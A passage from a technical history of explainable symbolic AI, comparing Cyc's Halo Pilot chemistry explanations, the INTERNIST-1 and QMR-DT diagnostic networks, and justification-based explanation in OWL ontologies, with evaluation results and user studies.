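Cycorp entered a system that used only part of Cyc. It combined the 6,000 concepts of OpenCyc, a free public version, with 8,000 from the full knowledge base and 1,000 new ones. This knowledge base was still about a hundred times as large as either rival's, but the team could not show that the extra knowledge had helped.

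Part of the gap in correctness came from the way Cycorp's system searched for answers. On multiple-choice questions, it first tried to prove one option right. If that failed, it tried to prove the others wrong, and it sometimes gave more than one letter, which earned no credit. The other teams had decided in advance which approach to use for each question. Cycorp scored slightly above 50% on the multiple-choice section, against about 70% for the other teams, but slightly outscored them on the questions that needed worked answers. A chemist would not have predicted that pattern from reading all of Cycorp's chemistry assertions.

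The extra knowledge also slowed Cycorp's system. After the teams revised their systems, Cycorp's took about 27 hours to finish the exam, compared with about half an hour for SRI's and 9 minutes for Ontoprise's.

**How the explanations differed.** All three teams built their explanations from the trace. Cyc could already produce English for any step, however small, so Cycorp's main task was to decide what to leave out, and it left out too little. Cyc explained every correct answer it gave, and the graders rarely found an error in the explanations, but some ran to more than 16 pages. One comment was that the calculations were "correct but once again buried". In the worst cases, which involved a lot of arithmetic, trivial steps obscured the chemical principle that a student was supposed to learn.

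The explanation scores exaggerate the difference between the systems, because graders seldom gave marks for explaining a wrong answer. SRI and Ontoprise each earned about 0.73 explanation marks per correctness mark, and Cycorp earned about 0.65. So Cyc's explanations were worse, but by less than the gap between 24% and 36% suggests. The graders also wanted answers in the style of a chemistry exam, and they disliked some detail that an engineer looking for a fault might have found useful.

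SRI's explanations got the best marks, and people had written most of the text in advance. For each important rule, an engineer supplied an opening sentence, a closing sentence and a list of other facts to explain separately. One exam question was about what happens when nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide mix. In about ten lines, SRI's system explained that the two compounds swap parts and that one of the products, nickel hydroxide, settles out as a solid because it doesn't dissolve in water.

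The templates took about three of the roughly 28 person-months spent on the whole system. Barker and colleagues acknowledge a more serious drawback. The engineer wrote many rules twice, once in logic and once in English, and the software didn't check that the two agreed. An explanation could also cite facts that the system hadn't used. If someone changed a rule without updating its template, students would get a clear and convincing explanation that didn't match the system's reasoning.

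This result is uncomfortable for Lenat and Marcus's claim, because the graders found Cyc's more faithful record hard to follow, while an auditor would have had reason to trust SRI's clearer explanations less. Automatically shortening the faithful record would avoid this dilemma, and researchers on logical ontologies have since worked on finding the smallest set of assertions needed to reach a given conclusion. Cycorp had reportedly made substantial progress on filtering by the time the results came out.

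**Why the systems failed.** The teams looked for the cause of every lost mark. Many errors came from people who had encoded chemistry without knowing much of it. SRI's engineers had entered a rule that only cations (positively charged ions) can be Lewis acids, which any chemist would have recognised as false. The rule was readable, but nobody who read it knew enough chemistry to spot the mistake, even though SRI was the only team that had employed chemists from the start. Cycorp and Ontoprise relied entirely on their own engineers, and later said they would do it differently.

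Other failures came from unstated assumptions. SRI's team had assumed that certain questions would always concern chemicals in solution, but the exam included one about a chemical heated to 300°C.

Some questions were too hard for all three systems. One asked for the acidity of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and whether the result was acceptable. The usual formula gives a pH of about 7.4, which is impossible because an acid can't have a pH above 7. A student who notices this can work out that the formula ignores the water's contribution. To answer the question, a program needs some representation of its own method and its limits. A trace would show that the program applied the formula correctly, but not that the formula was the wrong one to use.

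### What outsiders could check

Halo was unusual because Vulcan published the systems, the knowledge bases and all the graders' comments. Outsiders have had far less access to the rest of Cyc.

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the project in 1994, ten years after it began. *CYC: Building HAL*, a second-hand account on a University of New Mexico website, reports that Pratt was impressed by Cyc as an experiment but found it somewhat unstable and not what he had been led to expect. *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a later mailing-list post, calls Pratt's report a black eye for the project and takes it as a polite request that Lenat stop making claims without objective evidence. The visit is weak evidence about today's Cyc, which is far larger, and it bears more on Cyc's competence than on its traces. But few independent experts have published anything comparable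 since.

Ernest Davis of New York University and Gary Marcus complained in 2015, in a passage that Liu quotes, that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do, and that organisations that had evaluated it privately kept the results to themselves. In *Evaluating CYC* (2016), Davis called Cyc the most important project of its kind and suggested that the team choose any task it liked and show Cyc doing it well. The 2023 paper, which Marcus wrote with Lenat, explains Cyc's design better than most earlier publications, but its evidence is a set of worked examples, and it does not measure how well people can audit a long argument.

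Since then, checking has become harder. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017 and a fuller version for researchers in about 2019. According to Liu, the company had already taken most of its tutorials and reference material offline.

Liu concludes that Cyc has failed. It never learned by reading, and its known commercial uses resemble ordinary expert systems and database tools. This is persuasive evidence that Lenat did not build the general intelligence he wanted, but it is weaker evidence about readability, since a program can fall well short of general intelligence and still give an accurate account of its reasoning. Liu worked from publications, talks and archived web pages, and could not test the full system either.

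Liu's history describes an online discussion among anonymous people who said they were former employees. They wrote that much of Cyc's output on real projects came from algorithms that programmers had written by hand, sometimes the night before a demonstration, and that Lenat didn't always know. If that is true, Cyc's assertions explain less of its behaviour than Cycorp's descriptions imply. Liu calls these accounts unverified, and they are a reason to examine the code, but outsiders can't do that.

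Even less is public about how well Cycorp can correct Cyc without causing new errors. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total, partly because their work was less coherent. After Halo, Cycorp had yet to show that it could merge the new chemistry knowledge back into the main knowledge base. Lenat said that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the Cleveland Clinic's queries were there before the project started. Such reuse is a strong argument for a shared store of common sense, but it also means that a change made for one customer could alter another's answers.

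Lenat died on 31 August 2023 (Erdem 2023, *Douglas B. Lenat*). Cycorp's situation in 2026 is unclear. Its website was still advertising Cyc in 2025, when Liu wrote to ask who was running the company, how large the knowledge base had become and whether Cycorp had tried it on any public benchmarks, but received no reply.

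## Diagnostic networks in medicine, from INTERNIST-1 to QMR-DT

Unlike Cyc, diagnostic programs in medicine attach a number to nearly every assertion. Their builders recorded how often each disease produces each symptom or test result, and the programs combine those numbers to rank the diseases a patient may have. But a single diagnosis can depend on hundreds of these numbers.

The best-documented example began at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s. Harry Pople, a computer scientist, and Jack Myers, a professor of medicine, wanted a program that could diagnose across all of internal medicine. Pople's first programs tried to copy how Myers himself reached a diagnosis, and Myers recalls in *The Background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that people jokingly called the project "Jack in the box". The program became INTERNIST-1. Two later programs, QMR and QMR-DT, used its knowledge base with different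 inference methods, so comparing the three can show how much the answers depend on the knowledge and how much on the inference engine.

### Disease profiles and hand-set scores

INTERNIST-1 had a profile for each disease, listing the findings that can occur with it. A finding is a symptom, a physical sign, a test result or an item from the patient's history. By 1982 the knowledge base had over 500 profiles and about 3,550 findings, and it had taken 15 person-years of work, according to Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. The team set three kinds of score by judgement, after reading the literature and consulting specialists:

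- *Evoking strength*, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a finding suggests a disease. At 0 the finding is too common to suggest anything, and at 5 it proves the disease.
- *Frequency*, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. A 3 means about half of them.
- *Import*, from 1 to 5, belongs to the finding alone and measures how much it needs explaining. Doctors can easily disregard a finding with an import of 1, but some final diagnosis must account for a 5.

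The program converted these scores into points:

| Score | Finding present and in the profile (evoking strength) | Finding in the profile but absent (frequency) | Finding present but not in the profile (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has been drinking recently and has spider-like veins on the skin, jaundice and a fever. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, these findings add 10, 10, 4 and 1 points, or 25 in all. Most people with the disease lose their appetite, but this patient hasn't, which subtracts 15 points. The patient also has a finding with an import of 3 that isn't in the profile, which subtracts another 10 and brings the total to zero.

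INTERNIST-1 could accept a disease with a total score of zero, because only the gap between rival diseases mattered. It treated two diseases as rivals if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. It accepted the leading disease once it was 90 points ahead of its nearest rival, and otherwise it asked more questions. After accepting a diagnosis, it set aside the findings that this disease explained and started again on the rest, with bonus points for diseases related to the one it had accepted. It could not withdraw a diagnosis if contrary evidence appeared later.

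Each line of a profile is easy to read, but a doctor can't predict the program's diagnosis from the profile alone. The same score for alcoholic hepatitis could lead to a different diagnosis if another disease scored slightly higher, or if the program had already accepted a disease that explained the jaundice.

### The 1982 evaluation

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. They had not used that year's cases to develop the program. Of the first 42 cases, they kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base, which excluded cases the program could not have solved. The pathologists' findings, or universal agreement about a syndrome, determined the correct diagnoses.

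| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, out of 43 | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Diseases named that the patient didn't have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

This was close to the hospital's own doctors, although Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

The program's most frequent fault (six instances) was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. In one case it accepted hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by liver failure, as the explanation for low potassium. Low potassium helps bring on encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause. The disease's profile mixed findings that lead to the disease with findings that result from it, though a doctor reading the list would know which were which.

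INTERNIST-1 also counted related findings twice. People with too much of one form of bilirubin in their blood usually have it in their urine as well, and each finding added its own points to every disease that could explain it. A disease's total could therefore be too high, as with MYCIN's overlapping rules. Miller and colleagues wanted to add intermediate states such as "abnormal bilirubin metabolism", so that the two findings would count as one.

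INTERNIST-1 gave a simple account of its reasoning by printing, at each stage, the findings that the leading diagnosis explained and those it was disregarding for the moment. In a published consultation about a woman over 55 with liver disease, the first list had 24 findings and the second had 15. These lists helped doctors trace the program's reasoning, because they could see at once if a finding was on the wrong list. But the program counted a finding as explained if it merely appeared in the disease's profile, a treatment of explanation that Miller and colleagues called "shallow".

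### Turning the scores into probabilities

QMR (Quick Medical Reference) was INTERNIST-1's successor for personal computers. Doctors could also use it as an electronic textbook to look up the findings of a disease or the possible causes of a finding. A group based mainly at Stanford then rebuilt the older INTERNIST-1 knowledge base as QMR-DT, where DT stands for "decision-theoretic".

QMR-DT is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which the nodes are uncertain facts and the arrows show which facts directly affect the probability of others. It has two layers, with diseases above and findings below, and every arrow runs from a disease to a finding. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) count 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows. The average disease is therefore linked to about 76 findings, and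 the average finding to about 10 diseases.

The network needs three kinds of numbers. A *prior* is the probability of a disease when only the patient's age and sex are known. The team estimated the priors mainly from the records of about 192,000 patients who left American hospitals in 1984. A *link probability* is the chance that a disease, acting alone, produces a finding. For these, the team asked Randolph Miller, one of INTERNIST-1's developers, what the five frequency scores meant, and arrived at 0.025, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.985. A *leak* is the chance that a finding appears without any of the network's diseases causing it. The leak is 0.153 for a rapid heartbeat and about 6 in 100 million for a blood culture that grows the tularaemia bacterium.

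QMR-DT calculates how strongly a finding suggests a disease from how common the disease is, how often it produces the finding and what else could have produced it. It doesn't use the evoking strengths.

When several diseases could cause the same finding, the network assumes that each has its own independent chance of doing so. The finding is absent only if every disease that is present fails to cause it and the leak fails too:

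$$P(\text{finding absent}) = (1-\text{leak})\times\prod_{i\,\text{present}}(1-q_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the link probability for disease $i$. This is the *noisy-OR* formula. Any one of the diseases can produce the finding, as in a logical "or", but none is certain to. A finding with ten possible causes needs only ten link probabilities and a leak, instead of a separate probability for every combination of diseases.

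MYCIN's formula for combining two supporting rules has the same algebraic form, since $x+y(1-x)=1-(1-x)(1-y)$. MYCIN applied it from evidence to diseases, whereas QMR-DT applies it from diseases to findings, where it is often reasonable to assume that two causes act independently.

The assumption sometimes fails. Shwe and colleagues point out that an overactive parathyroid gland and a cancer called myeloma both weaken the muscles by raising calcium in the blood, so their effects are not independent. The network also represents a history of smoking as an effect of a heart attack, because it treats every finding except age and sex as caused by disease. A reader can understand that link and see that it points the wrong way. The team knew about these faults but left them in the first version, planning to correct any that turned out to matter for diagnosis.

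### Explaining away

Shwe and colleagues give an example in which the noisy-OR assumption is accurate. Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) and cancer of the right colon can each cause hidden bleeding, which a stool test detects. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that 2% of patients have diverticulitis and 1% have the cancer, that each disease has a 0.5 chance of producing a positive test, and that the leak is 0.01.

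| Diseases present | Probability before the test | Chance of a positive test | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9702 | 0.01 | 0.00970 |
| Diverticulitis only | 0.0198 | 0.505 | 0.01000 |
| Cancer only | 0.0098 | 0.505 | 0.00495 |
| Both | 0.0002 | 0.7525 | 0.00015 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.02480 |

The test comes back positive. The two rows with cancer make up 0.0051 of the total of 0.0248, so the probability of cancer rises from 1% to about 21%.

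A scan then shows that the patient definitely has diverticulitis. Only the second and fourth rows are still possible, and the probability of cancer falls to 0.00015 / 0.01015, or about 1.5%. Cancer has become less likely because diverticulitis already accounts for the positive test, even though the scan isn't evidence about cancer and no link in the network joins the two diseases. This is called *explaining away*, and doctors reason this way when they stop looking for a second cause.

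Explaining away makes QMR-DT's answers more sensible than INTERNIST-1's point totals, but also harder to trace. The program ranks cancer so low because of the scan, which has no link to cancer. To discover this, a doctor would have to look at every other disease that could explain the patient's findings, and then at the evidence for each.

One way to explain a network's conclusion is to list the findings with their *evidence weights*. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision in Probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 1996) describes this standard measure. A finding's weight is the logarithm of its probability if the patient has the disease divided by its probability otherwise. Such a list is short and resembles the way doctors discuss a case. In the example, though, a positive test multiplies the odds of cancer by about 50 if the patient doesn't have diverticulitis,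 and by only 1.5 if the patient does. A list of weights can therefore explain one patient's diagnosis fairly and still mislead a doctor who applies it to the next patient.

### Why exact answers take so long

The simplest way to calculate a diagnosis is to extend the table above to every combination of diseases. With 534 diseases, the table would have $2^{534}$ rows. Shwe and colleagues estimated that a computer 30 times as fast as the supercomputers of their day would need more than $10^{144}$ years for this calculation.

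Heckerman (1989), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, found a much faster method, called Quickscore. It relies on the fact that absent findings are easy to handle. If a finding is absent, each disease is either absent too or present and failed to cause it, and the program can deal with the diseases one at a time. With $p_i$ for the prior of disease $i$,

$$P(\text{finding absent})=(1-\text{leak})\times\prod_{i}\big[(1-p_i)+p_i(1-q_i)\big].$$

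In the bowel example this is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.995, or 0.9752. The chance of a positive test is therefore 0.0248, as in the table, but the calculation used one factor per disease instead of one row per combination.

Positive findings don't separate in this way, because each one makes its possible causes compete. Quickscore gets around the problem by rewriting positive findings in terms of absent ones. For two findings A and B,

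$$P(\text{both present})=1-P(\text{A absent})-P(\text{B absent})+P(\text{both absent}).$$

The number of terms doubles with each positive finding, so $m$ findings need $2^m$ terms. Nine positive findings took less than a minute on a Macintosh of the time, but harder cases have many more. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 1999) used 48 difficult published cases with a median of 36 positive findings, and estimated that Quickscore would take 50 years on average. Computers have become far faster since then, but one of those cases had 61 positive findings, which require more than 30 million times as many terms as 36 findings do.

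In practice, QMR-DT's answers to hard cases are approximations, and someone checking an answer has to consider how the program approximated it. The original team used random sampling, in which the program tried 40,000 combinations of diseases and gave more weight to those that fitted the findings. Two runs on the same patient with the same knowledge base usually gave similar probabilities, but for one heart attack patient the correlation between the runs' leading probabilities was only 0.61.

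In *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets*, Henrion (1991) searched instead for the most probable combinations of diseases, reasoning that having more than five or six at once is too unlikely to matter. This method gives upper and lower limits on the diagnostic probabilities, so a checker knows how wrong the answer could be.

Jaakkola and Jordan's *variational* method simplifies the network itself. For some of the positive findings, the program replaces the noisy-OR formula with a simpler one that never underestimates the finding's probability. Under the simpler formula, a finding multiplies the odds of each disease by a fixed factor, whatever other diseases are present. One disease no longer makes another less likely by explaining the finding, so the program can adjust the priors and remove the finding from the diagram. The program chooses the factors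 to fit each patient and treats the most influential findings exactly. On the four cases small enough to solve exactly, the method took 0.85 seconds with 12 findings treated exactly, compared with 27 seconds for Quickscore, and the leading probabilities were close to the exact values.

The program has then used a different network from the one the doctors wrote. Someone who follows the original links will not reproduce its answer, because the program has removed some links and adjusted the priors for this patient. Its disease probabilities are also estimates without guaranteed limits, although Jaakkola and Jordan show how to calculate limits separately. If the program simplified the only positive test in the bowel example, it would put the probability of cancer at about 12% instead of 21%. This is a harsh test because the method normally keeps such an important finding exact, but nothing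 in the simplified network would reveal the error. For the other 44 cases, Jaakkola and Jordan could only compare their results with long sampling runs.

### Testing QMR-DT and its rivals

The second part of *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (Middleton, Shwe and colleagues, 1991) compares where QMR-DT and QMR ranked the one correct disease in each of 23 teaching cases.

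| Correct disease ranked | QMR | QMR-DT | QMR-DT with the same leak for every finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| In the top 5 | 21 | 18 | 14 |
| In the top 20 | 22 | 20 | 16 |

The difference between QMR and QMR-DT was not statistically significant. With only 23 cases, the test could have missed a moderate difference, and the team had to use QMR without the back-and-forth questioning its developers had designed it for. Still, two very different inference engines did about equally well with nearly the same medical knowledge, which suggests that much of the accuracy came from the information about which findings go with which diseases.

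Giving every disease the same prior made little difference, but giving every finding the same leak made the results significantly worse. In one patient with spasms of the oesophagus, the correct disease dropped from 4th place to 445th.

The leaks were also the least certain numbers. To set them, one member of the team had estimated, for 44 findings, how often a significant disease was the cause, and the team then fitted a straight line between those estimates and the import scores. The line accounted for 41% of the variation. A leak also isn't really a separate assertion, because the team calculated it from the priors and links of all the diseases that can cause the finding. If somebody corrects one disease's prior, the leaks of about 76 findings should change too.

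QMR-DT gave a man with primary aldosteronism, a disorder of the adrenal glands, a zero probability of having it. The hospital statistics listed 3,000 patients with the disease, all of them women, because the number of men was too small to report. The program had subtracted the number of women from the total and set the prior for men to zero, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. The mistake was obvious and easy to correct once the team looked at the number, but nobody had noticed it among tens of thousands of others until this case failed.

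Users could also introduce errors, because they had to describe each patient in the program's vocabulary. INTERNIST-1 had terms for more than 40 kinds of heart murmur but no general term for a murmur. To record that a patient had no murmur, Middleton and colleagues entered one common kind as absent, but this didn't count against diseases whose profiles didn't include that kind.

Shwe and colleagues cite a study in which QMR did better than the hospital team on patients who were difficult to diagnose. The broadest comparison from the period is Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from actual patients. The researchers entered them into QMR and three other programs, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel, using each developer's own vocabulary, and scored the ranked lists of diagnoses.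 No program did best on every measure. These studies measured how good the diagnoses were, so a good score doesn't show that a doctor could have found the cause of a bad diagnosis.

### How much wrong numbers matter

With more than 40,000 links, many of the numbers are bound to be wrong. Henrion and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding errors to three networks for liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 nodes, taken from a knowledge base related to INTERNIST-1. They multiplied or divided the odds behind each probability by a random factor. At the lowest setting, a typical error was tenfold, enough to turn a link probability of 0.5 into 0.91 or 0.09. At the next setting, it was a hundredfold.

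They made ten noisy copies of each network for each setting and each kind of number, and ran every test case through every copy, which took 291,200 runs. They measured the average probability that a network gave to the truth, meaning the presence of a disease the patient had or the absence of one the patient didn't have. Even large errors reduced this average only modestly. Errors in the links did the most harm, mainly by making the networks miss diseases, while errors in the leaks led to more false alarms.

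This is the best evidence from these systems that a whole can be more reliable than its parts. A single exception can break one of Cyc's long arguments, but a diagnosis combines evidence from many findings. If 25 findings point to a disease about equally strongly, together they provide 25 times as much evidence as one finding, whereas 25 independent errors of similar size typically add up to only five times one error. Strong conclusions can also tolerate large errors. If the odds for a disease should be 10,000 to 1 and the program puts them ten times too low, it still gives the disease a probability of 99.9%.

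The researchers explain that part of the steadiness came from how they measured it. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain findings have a disease. A program that always gives 70% gets the same average score as one that gives 100% to a random half of these patients and 40% to the rest. The errors cancel out across patients, but an individual patient may get the wrong treatment.

Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the experiment on Hepar II, a network for 11 liver diseases, with the records of 699 real patients. The average probability of the true diagnosis again did not fall as they added noise, and it rose slightly. But the order of the most likely diseases changed for individual patients. They then counted how often the leading diagnosis was correct in Hepar II and seven smaller medical networks, and accuracy fell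 in all eight as the noise increased. Small errors had little effect, up to a typical factor of about 1.6 in the odds, which would turn a probability of 0.5 into 0.61 or 0.39.

So the networks still work with rough numbers, but less well than the original averages suggested. Both experiments also used random errors and did not change the links. Henrion and colleagues generated their test patients from the unaltered network, so a missing disease or a link pointing the wrong way could not have shown up as an error. Their method also could not produce a probability of exactly zero, the error that hid aldosteronism in men. They concluded that getting the diseases, findings and links right is much more important than making the numbers precise.

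That is encouraging for human reviewers, who find it easier to judge whether a disease causes a symptom than whether it does so 50% or 60% of the time. Reviewers can also concentrate on the numbers that matter most. In Hepar II, errors in the numbers for laboratory tests reduced accuracy more than errors in those for the patient's history or physical examination.

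## Explaining unexpected conclusions in logical ontologies

A conclusion in a logical ontology is usually easier to trace than one of QMR-DT's diagnoses, because a few assertions are often enough to prove it. Programs can find those assertions among hundreds of thousands.

The most widely used language for such ontologies is OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which became a standard in 2004. OWL builds on *description logic*, a family of formal languages for defining classes in terms of other classes and relations. OWL users call an assertion an *axiom* and an inference engine a *reasoner*. Description logics can express less than Cyc's language, but this restriction generally allows a reasoner to determine whether a conclusion follows, given enough time.

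### What a reasoner works out

*Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (Yang, Chen and Sattler, 2026) gives the first axiom below as an example. The other three were added here for illustration.

| | In English | In description logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A teacher is the same thing as a person who teaches some course and works at some school. | $\text{Teacher} \equiv \text{Person} \sqcap \exists \text{teaches}.\text{Course} \sqcap \exists \text{worksAt}.\text{School}$ |
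| 2 | Every coach is a person who teaches some swimming course. | $\text{Coach} \sqsubseteq \text{Person} \sqcap \exists \text{teaches}.\text{SwimmingCourse}$ |
| 3 | Every swimming course is a course. | $\text{SwimmingCourse} \sqsubseteq \text{Course}$ |
| 4 | Every coach works at some school. | $\text{Coach} \sqsubseteq \exists \text{worksAt}.\text{School}$ |

A coach works at a school and teaches a swimming course, which is a kind of course. Coaches therefore fit the definition of a teacher in axiom 1, so the reasoner infers that every coach is a teacher. It compares all the named classes in the same way and arranges them in a hierarchy.

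A reasoner also finds classes that cannot have any members. Suppose somebody adds that every coach is a volunteer and that no volunteer is a teacher. A coach would then have to be a teacher and not be one, so the reasoner concludes that no coaches can exist. *Justification Based Explanation in Ontologies* (Horridge, 2011) describes how early OWL editors showed the names of such classes in red and gave no other clue. Developers removed axioms by trial and error until the names were no longer red.

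Unlike Cyc's default assertions, these axioms have no exceptions. Adding an axiom can produce new conclusions, but it never cancels an old one. Four axioms that prove a conclusion on their own will still prove it in an ontology with 300,000 others, so a reader who wants to know why it follows can ignore the rest, which nobody could safely do with MYCIN's rules or a trace from Cyc.

### Finding the axioms responsible

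A *justification* is a smallest set of axioms that is enough to entail a given conclusion. In symbols, a set $J$ is a justification for a conclusion $\eta$ in an ontology $O$ if

$$J \subseteq O, \qquad J \models \eta, \qquad \text{and no proper subset of } J \text{ entails } \eta.$$

The symbol $\models$ means "entails". "Smallest" means only that every axiom in the set is necessary, so one conclusion can have several justifications of different sizes. In the example, axioms 1 to 4 are a justification for "every coach is a teacher", because the conclusion no longer follows if any of them is removed.

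Horridge credits Stefan Schlobach and Ronald Cornet with introducing this kind of explanation to description logic in 2003, in work on a large ontology for intensive care. Aditya Kalyanpur, Bijan Parsia and colleagues then built it into the ontology editor Swoop, and other editors adopted it.

The simplest way for a program to find a justification is to start with the whole ontology and try removing each axiom in turn. If the conclusion still follows without the axiom, the program leaves it out for good, and if not, the program puts it back. The axioms that remain at the end form a justification.

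This takes one check per axiom, which is far too slow for an ontology the size of SNOMED CT. Practical programs start with a few axioms that share terms with the conclusion, add more until the conclusion follows, and then shrink the set by discarding axioms in large blocks. They can also begin by extracting a *module*, a part of the ontology guaranteed to contain every justification for the conclusion. Horridge cites an average of about 53 axioms for one type of module in SNOMED CT, which has more than 380,000 axioms in total.

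One justification is not always enough. Suppose the school's ontology also has these two axioms:

5. Every coach belongs to the sports department.
6. Everyone in the sports department is a teacher.

Somebody who corrects axiom 1 will find that coaches are still teachers, because axioms 5 and 6 prove it separately. To find all the justifications, a program can build a *hitting-set tree*:

1. It finds any justification, for example axioms 1 to 4, and puts it at the root.
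2. It draws a branch for each of the four axioms. On each branch it removes that axiom and looks for another justification in what remains. Here, every branch leads to axioms 5 and 6.
3. It draws two more branches from each of those points, one without axiom 5 and one without axiom 6. The conclusion no longer follows on any of them, so the program stops.

The finished tree contains every justification, and each path through it lists a set of axioms whose removal would block the conclusion. A *repair* is a smallest set of this kind, and it must include at least one axiom from every justification. This example has eight repairs, since any of the first four axioms can be paired with either of the last two.

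All eight repairs remove the conclusion, but some don't make sense. Deleting axioms 3 and 5, for example, would also stop swimming courses from counting as courses, and the reasoner can't detect that this is a mistake.

### A million reasons from 60 axioms

Even a short and simple ontology can have far too many justifications for anyone to read. Horridge gives a construction, from work by Franz Baader and colleagues in 2007, that uses three axioms for each step $i$:

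$$A_{i-1} \sqsubseteq B_i \sqcap C_i, \qquad B_i \sqsubseteq A_i, \qquad C_i \sqsubseteq A_i.$$

Everything in class $A_0$ is in both $B_1$ and $C_1$, and everything in either $B_1$ or $C_1$ is in $A_1$. The same pattern leads from $A_1$ to $A_2$, and so on up to $A_n$. A proof that everything in $A_0$ is also in $A_n$ can go through $B$ or $C$ at every step, so there are $2^n$ justifications. With 20 steps, the ontology has 60 axioms, which would fit on two pages, but this one conclusion has 1,048,576 justifications of 40 axioms each.

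There are far fewer repairs. Deleting either the first axiom of any one step or both of its others breaks that step and blocks the conclusion. This gives two repairs per step, or 40 in all.

Conversely, a conclusion can have few justifications but many possible repairs. If it has 20 non-overlapping justifications of two axioms each, a person could read all 40 axioms in a few minutes. But a repair has to remove one axiom from each pair, so there are again $2^{20}$ possibilities.

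### How many justifications real ontologies have

Horridge, Parsia and Sattler (2012), in *Extracting Justifications from BioPortal Ontologies*, studied justifications in real ontologies from BioPortal, an online biomedical collection. They used the 72 ontologies in which at least one conclusion followed from other axioms, even if it was also stated directly. These ontologies had 10,645 axioms on average, and the largest had 176,113. The program had ten minutes to find all the justifications for each conclusion.

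It succeeded for every conclusion in 65 of the 72 ontologies. In all but six, it took at most ten seconds for 99% of the conclusions. Most justifications were short. Only 11 ontologies averaged more than five axioms per justification, and the largest justification had 37.

But some conclusions had a great many justifications. The highest complete count was 837, and for one conclusion the program had found 1,494 when it ran out of time. In *The Justificatory Structure of the NCBO BioPortal Ontologies*, Bail, Horridge and colleagues call multiple justifications a significant cognitive challenge to users. Students in one of Horridge's experiments spent an average of about two and a half minutes on each justification, and at that pace 837 would take about 35 hours.

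These results still support much of the case for explicit knowledge bases. For most conclusions, a program could find a short explanation in seconds, and the explanation used the axioms that people had written. Cyc's long traces and the Halo Pilot's templates each had only some of these properties.

### Whether people understand them

A justification lists the premises of an argument and leaves the reader to work out how they lead to the conclusion. Horridge had noticed that people sometimes couldn't do this, including with an example that somebody had posted to a mailing list. It came from an ontology about movies, in which the reasoner had concluded that there can be no people. In English, the justification is roughly:

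1. No person is a movie.
2. Everything R-rated is a "CatMovie".
3. Every "CatMovie" is a movie.
4. A thing is R-rated exactly when it has a thriller script or all its violence levels are high.
5. Anything that has a violence level is a movie.

The trouble is in axiom 4. In logic, "all its violence levels are high" is true of anything that has no violence level, just as it is true that all the unicorns in an empty field are white. Logicians call such statements *vacuously true*. Anything without a violence level, such as a chair, is therefore R-rated by axiom 4, and so a movie by axioms 2 and 3. Anything with a violence level is a movie by axiom 5. Everything is therefore a movie, including every person. But by axiom 1 no person is a movie, so there can be no people.

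Each line is easy to read, but most English speakers would take axiom 4 to be about things that have a violence level. Some people who saw this justification questioned whether it was one. In Horridge's first study, many participants missed the same pattern, including developers of reasoners and people with years of OWL experience.

That study had 12 participants, all staff or students in computer science at the University of Manchester. Each saw a selection from a pool of 100 justifications, explained aloud how the axioms led to the conclusion, and rated how hard this was. Horridge replaced all the names with codes such as C1, because a biologist in a trial run had seemed to understand a difficult justification but had only guessed from the names. Out of 227 ratings, 69 (30%) were "difficult" or worse, and 35 of those were "impossible". All but one participant rated at least one justification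 impossible. Horridge had started from justifications that looked hard and made easier versions of them, so these figures don't apply to ordinary justifications. But every justification that somebody rated impossible came unaltered from a real ontology.

Horridge used these observations to build a model that predicts how hard a justification is. For example, it adds 100 points for each different type of axiom, 50 for each level of nesting, and 50 if a condition might be vacuously true. Horridge set the weights largely by eye, then tested the model on justifications of four to ten axioms from published ontologies, choosing some with low scores and some with high ones. Participants saw a set of axioms and a conclusion, again in codes, and had to decide whether the conclusion followed, which it always did.

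| Participants | Correct on justifications rated easy | Correct on justifications rated hard |
|---|---|---|
| 7 researchers and PhD students with over two years' experience | 18 of 21 | 2 of 14 |
| 14 master's students on a five-week OWL course | 20 of 42 | 11 of 42 |

The students' results on the hard items overstate how well they understood them. Eight of their 11 correct answers were for the same justification. Horridge later gave the same items to three experienced OWL users, who thought aloud while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. None of them understood that justification, but two still answered correctly, one because the first and last lines looked alike.

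The test was harder in one way than using an ontology editor, where users know that the conclusion follows and can see meaningful names. It also left out justifications of medium difficulty. The groups were small, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Even so, the experienced group got only two of 14 answers right on the hard justifications, none of which had more than ten axioms. A justification can be much shorter than the ontology and still be too hard for most of its readers.

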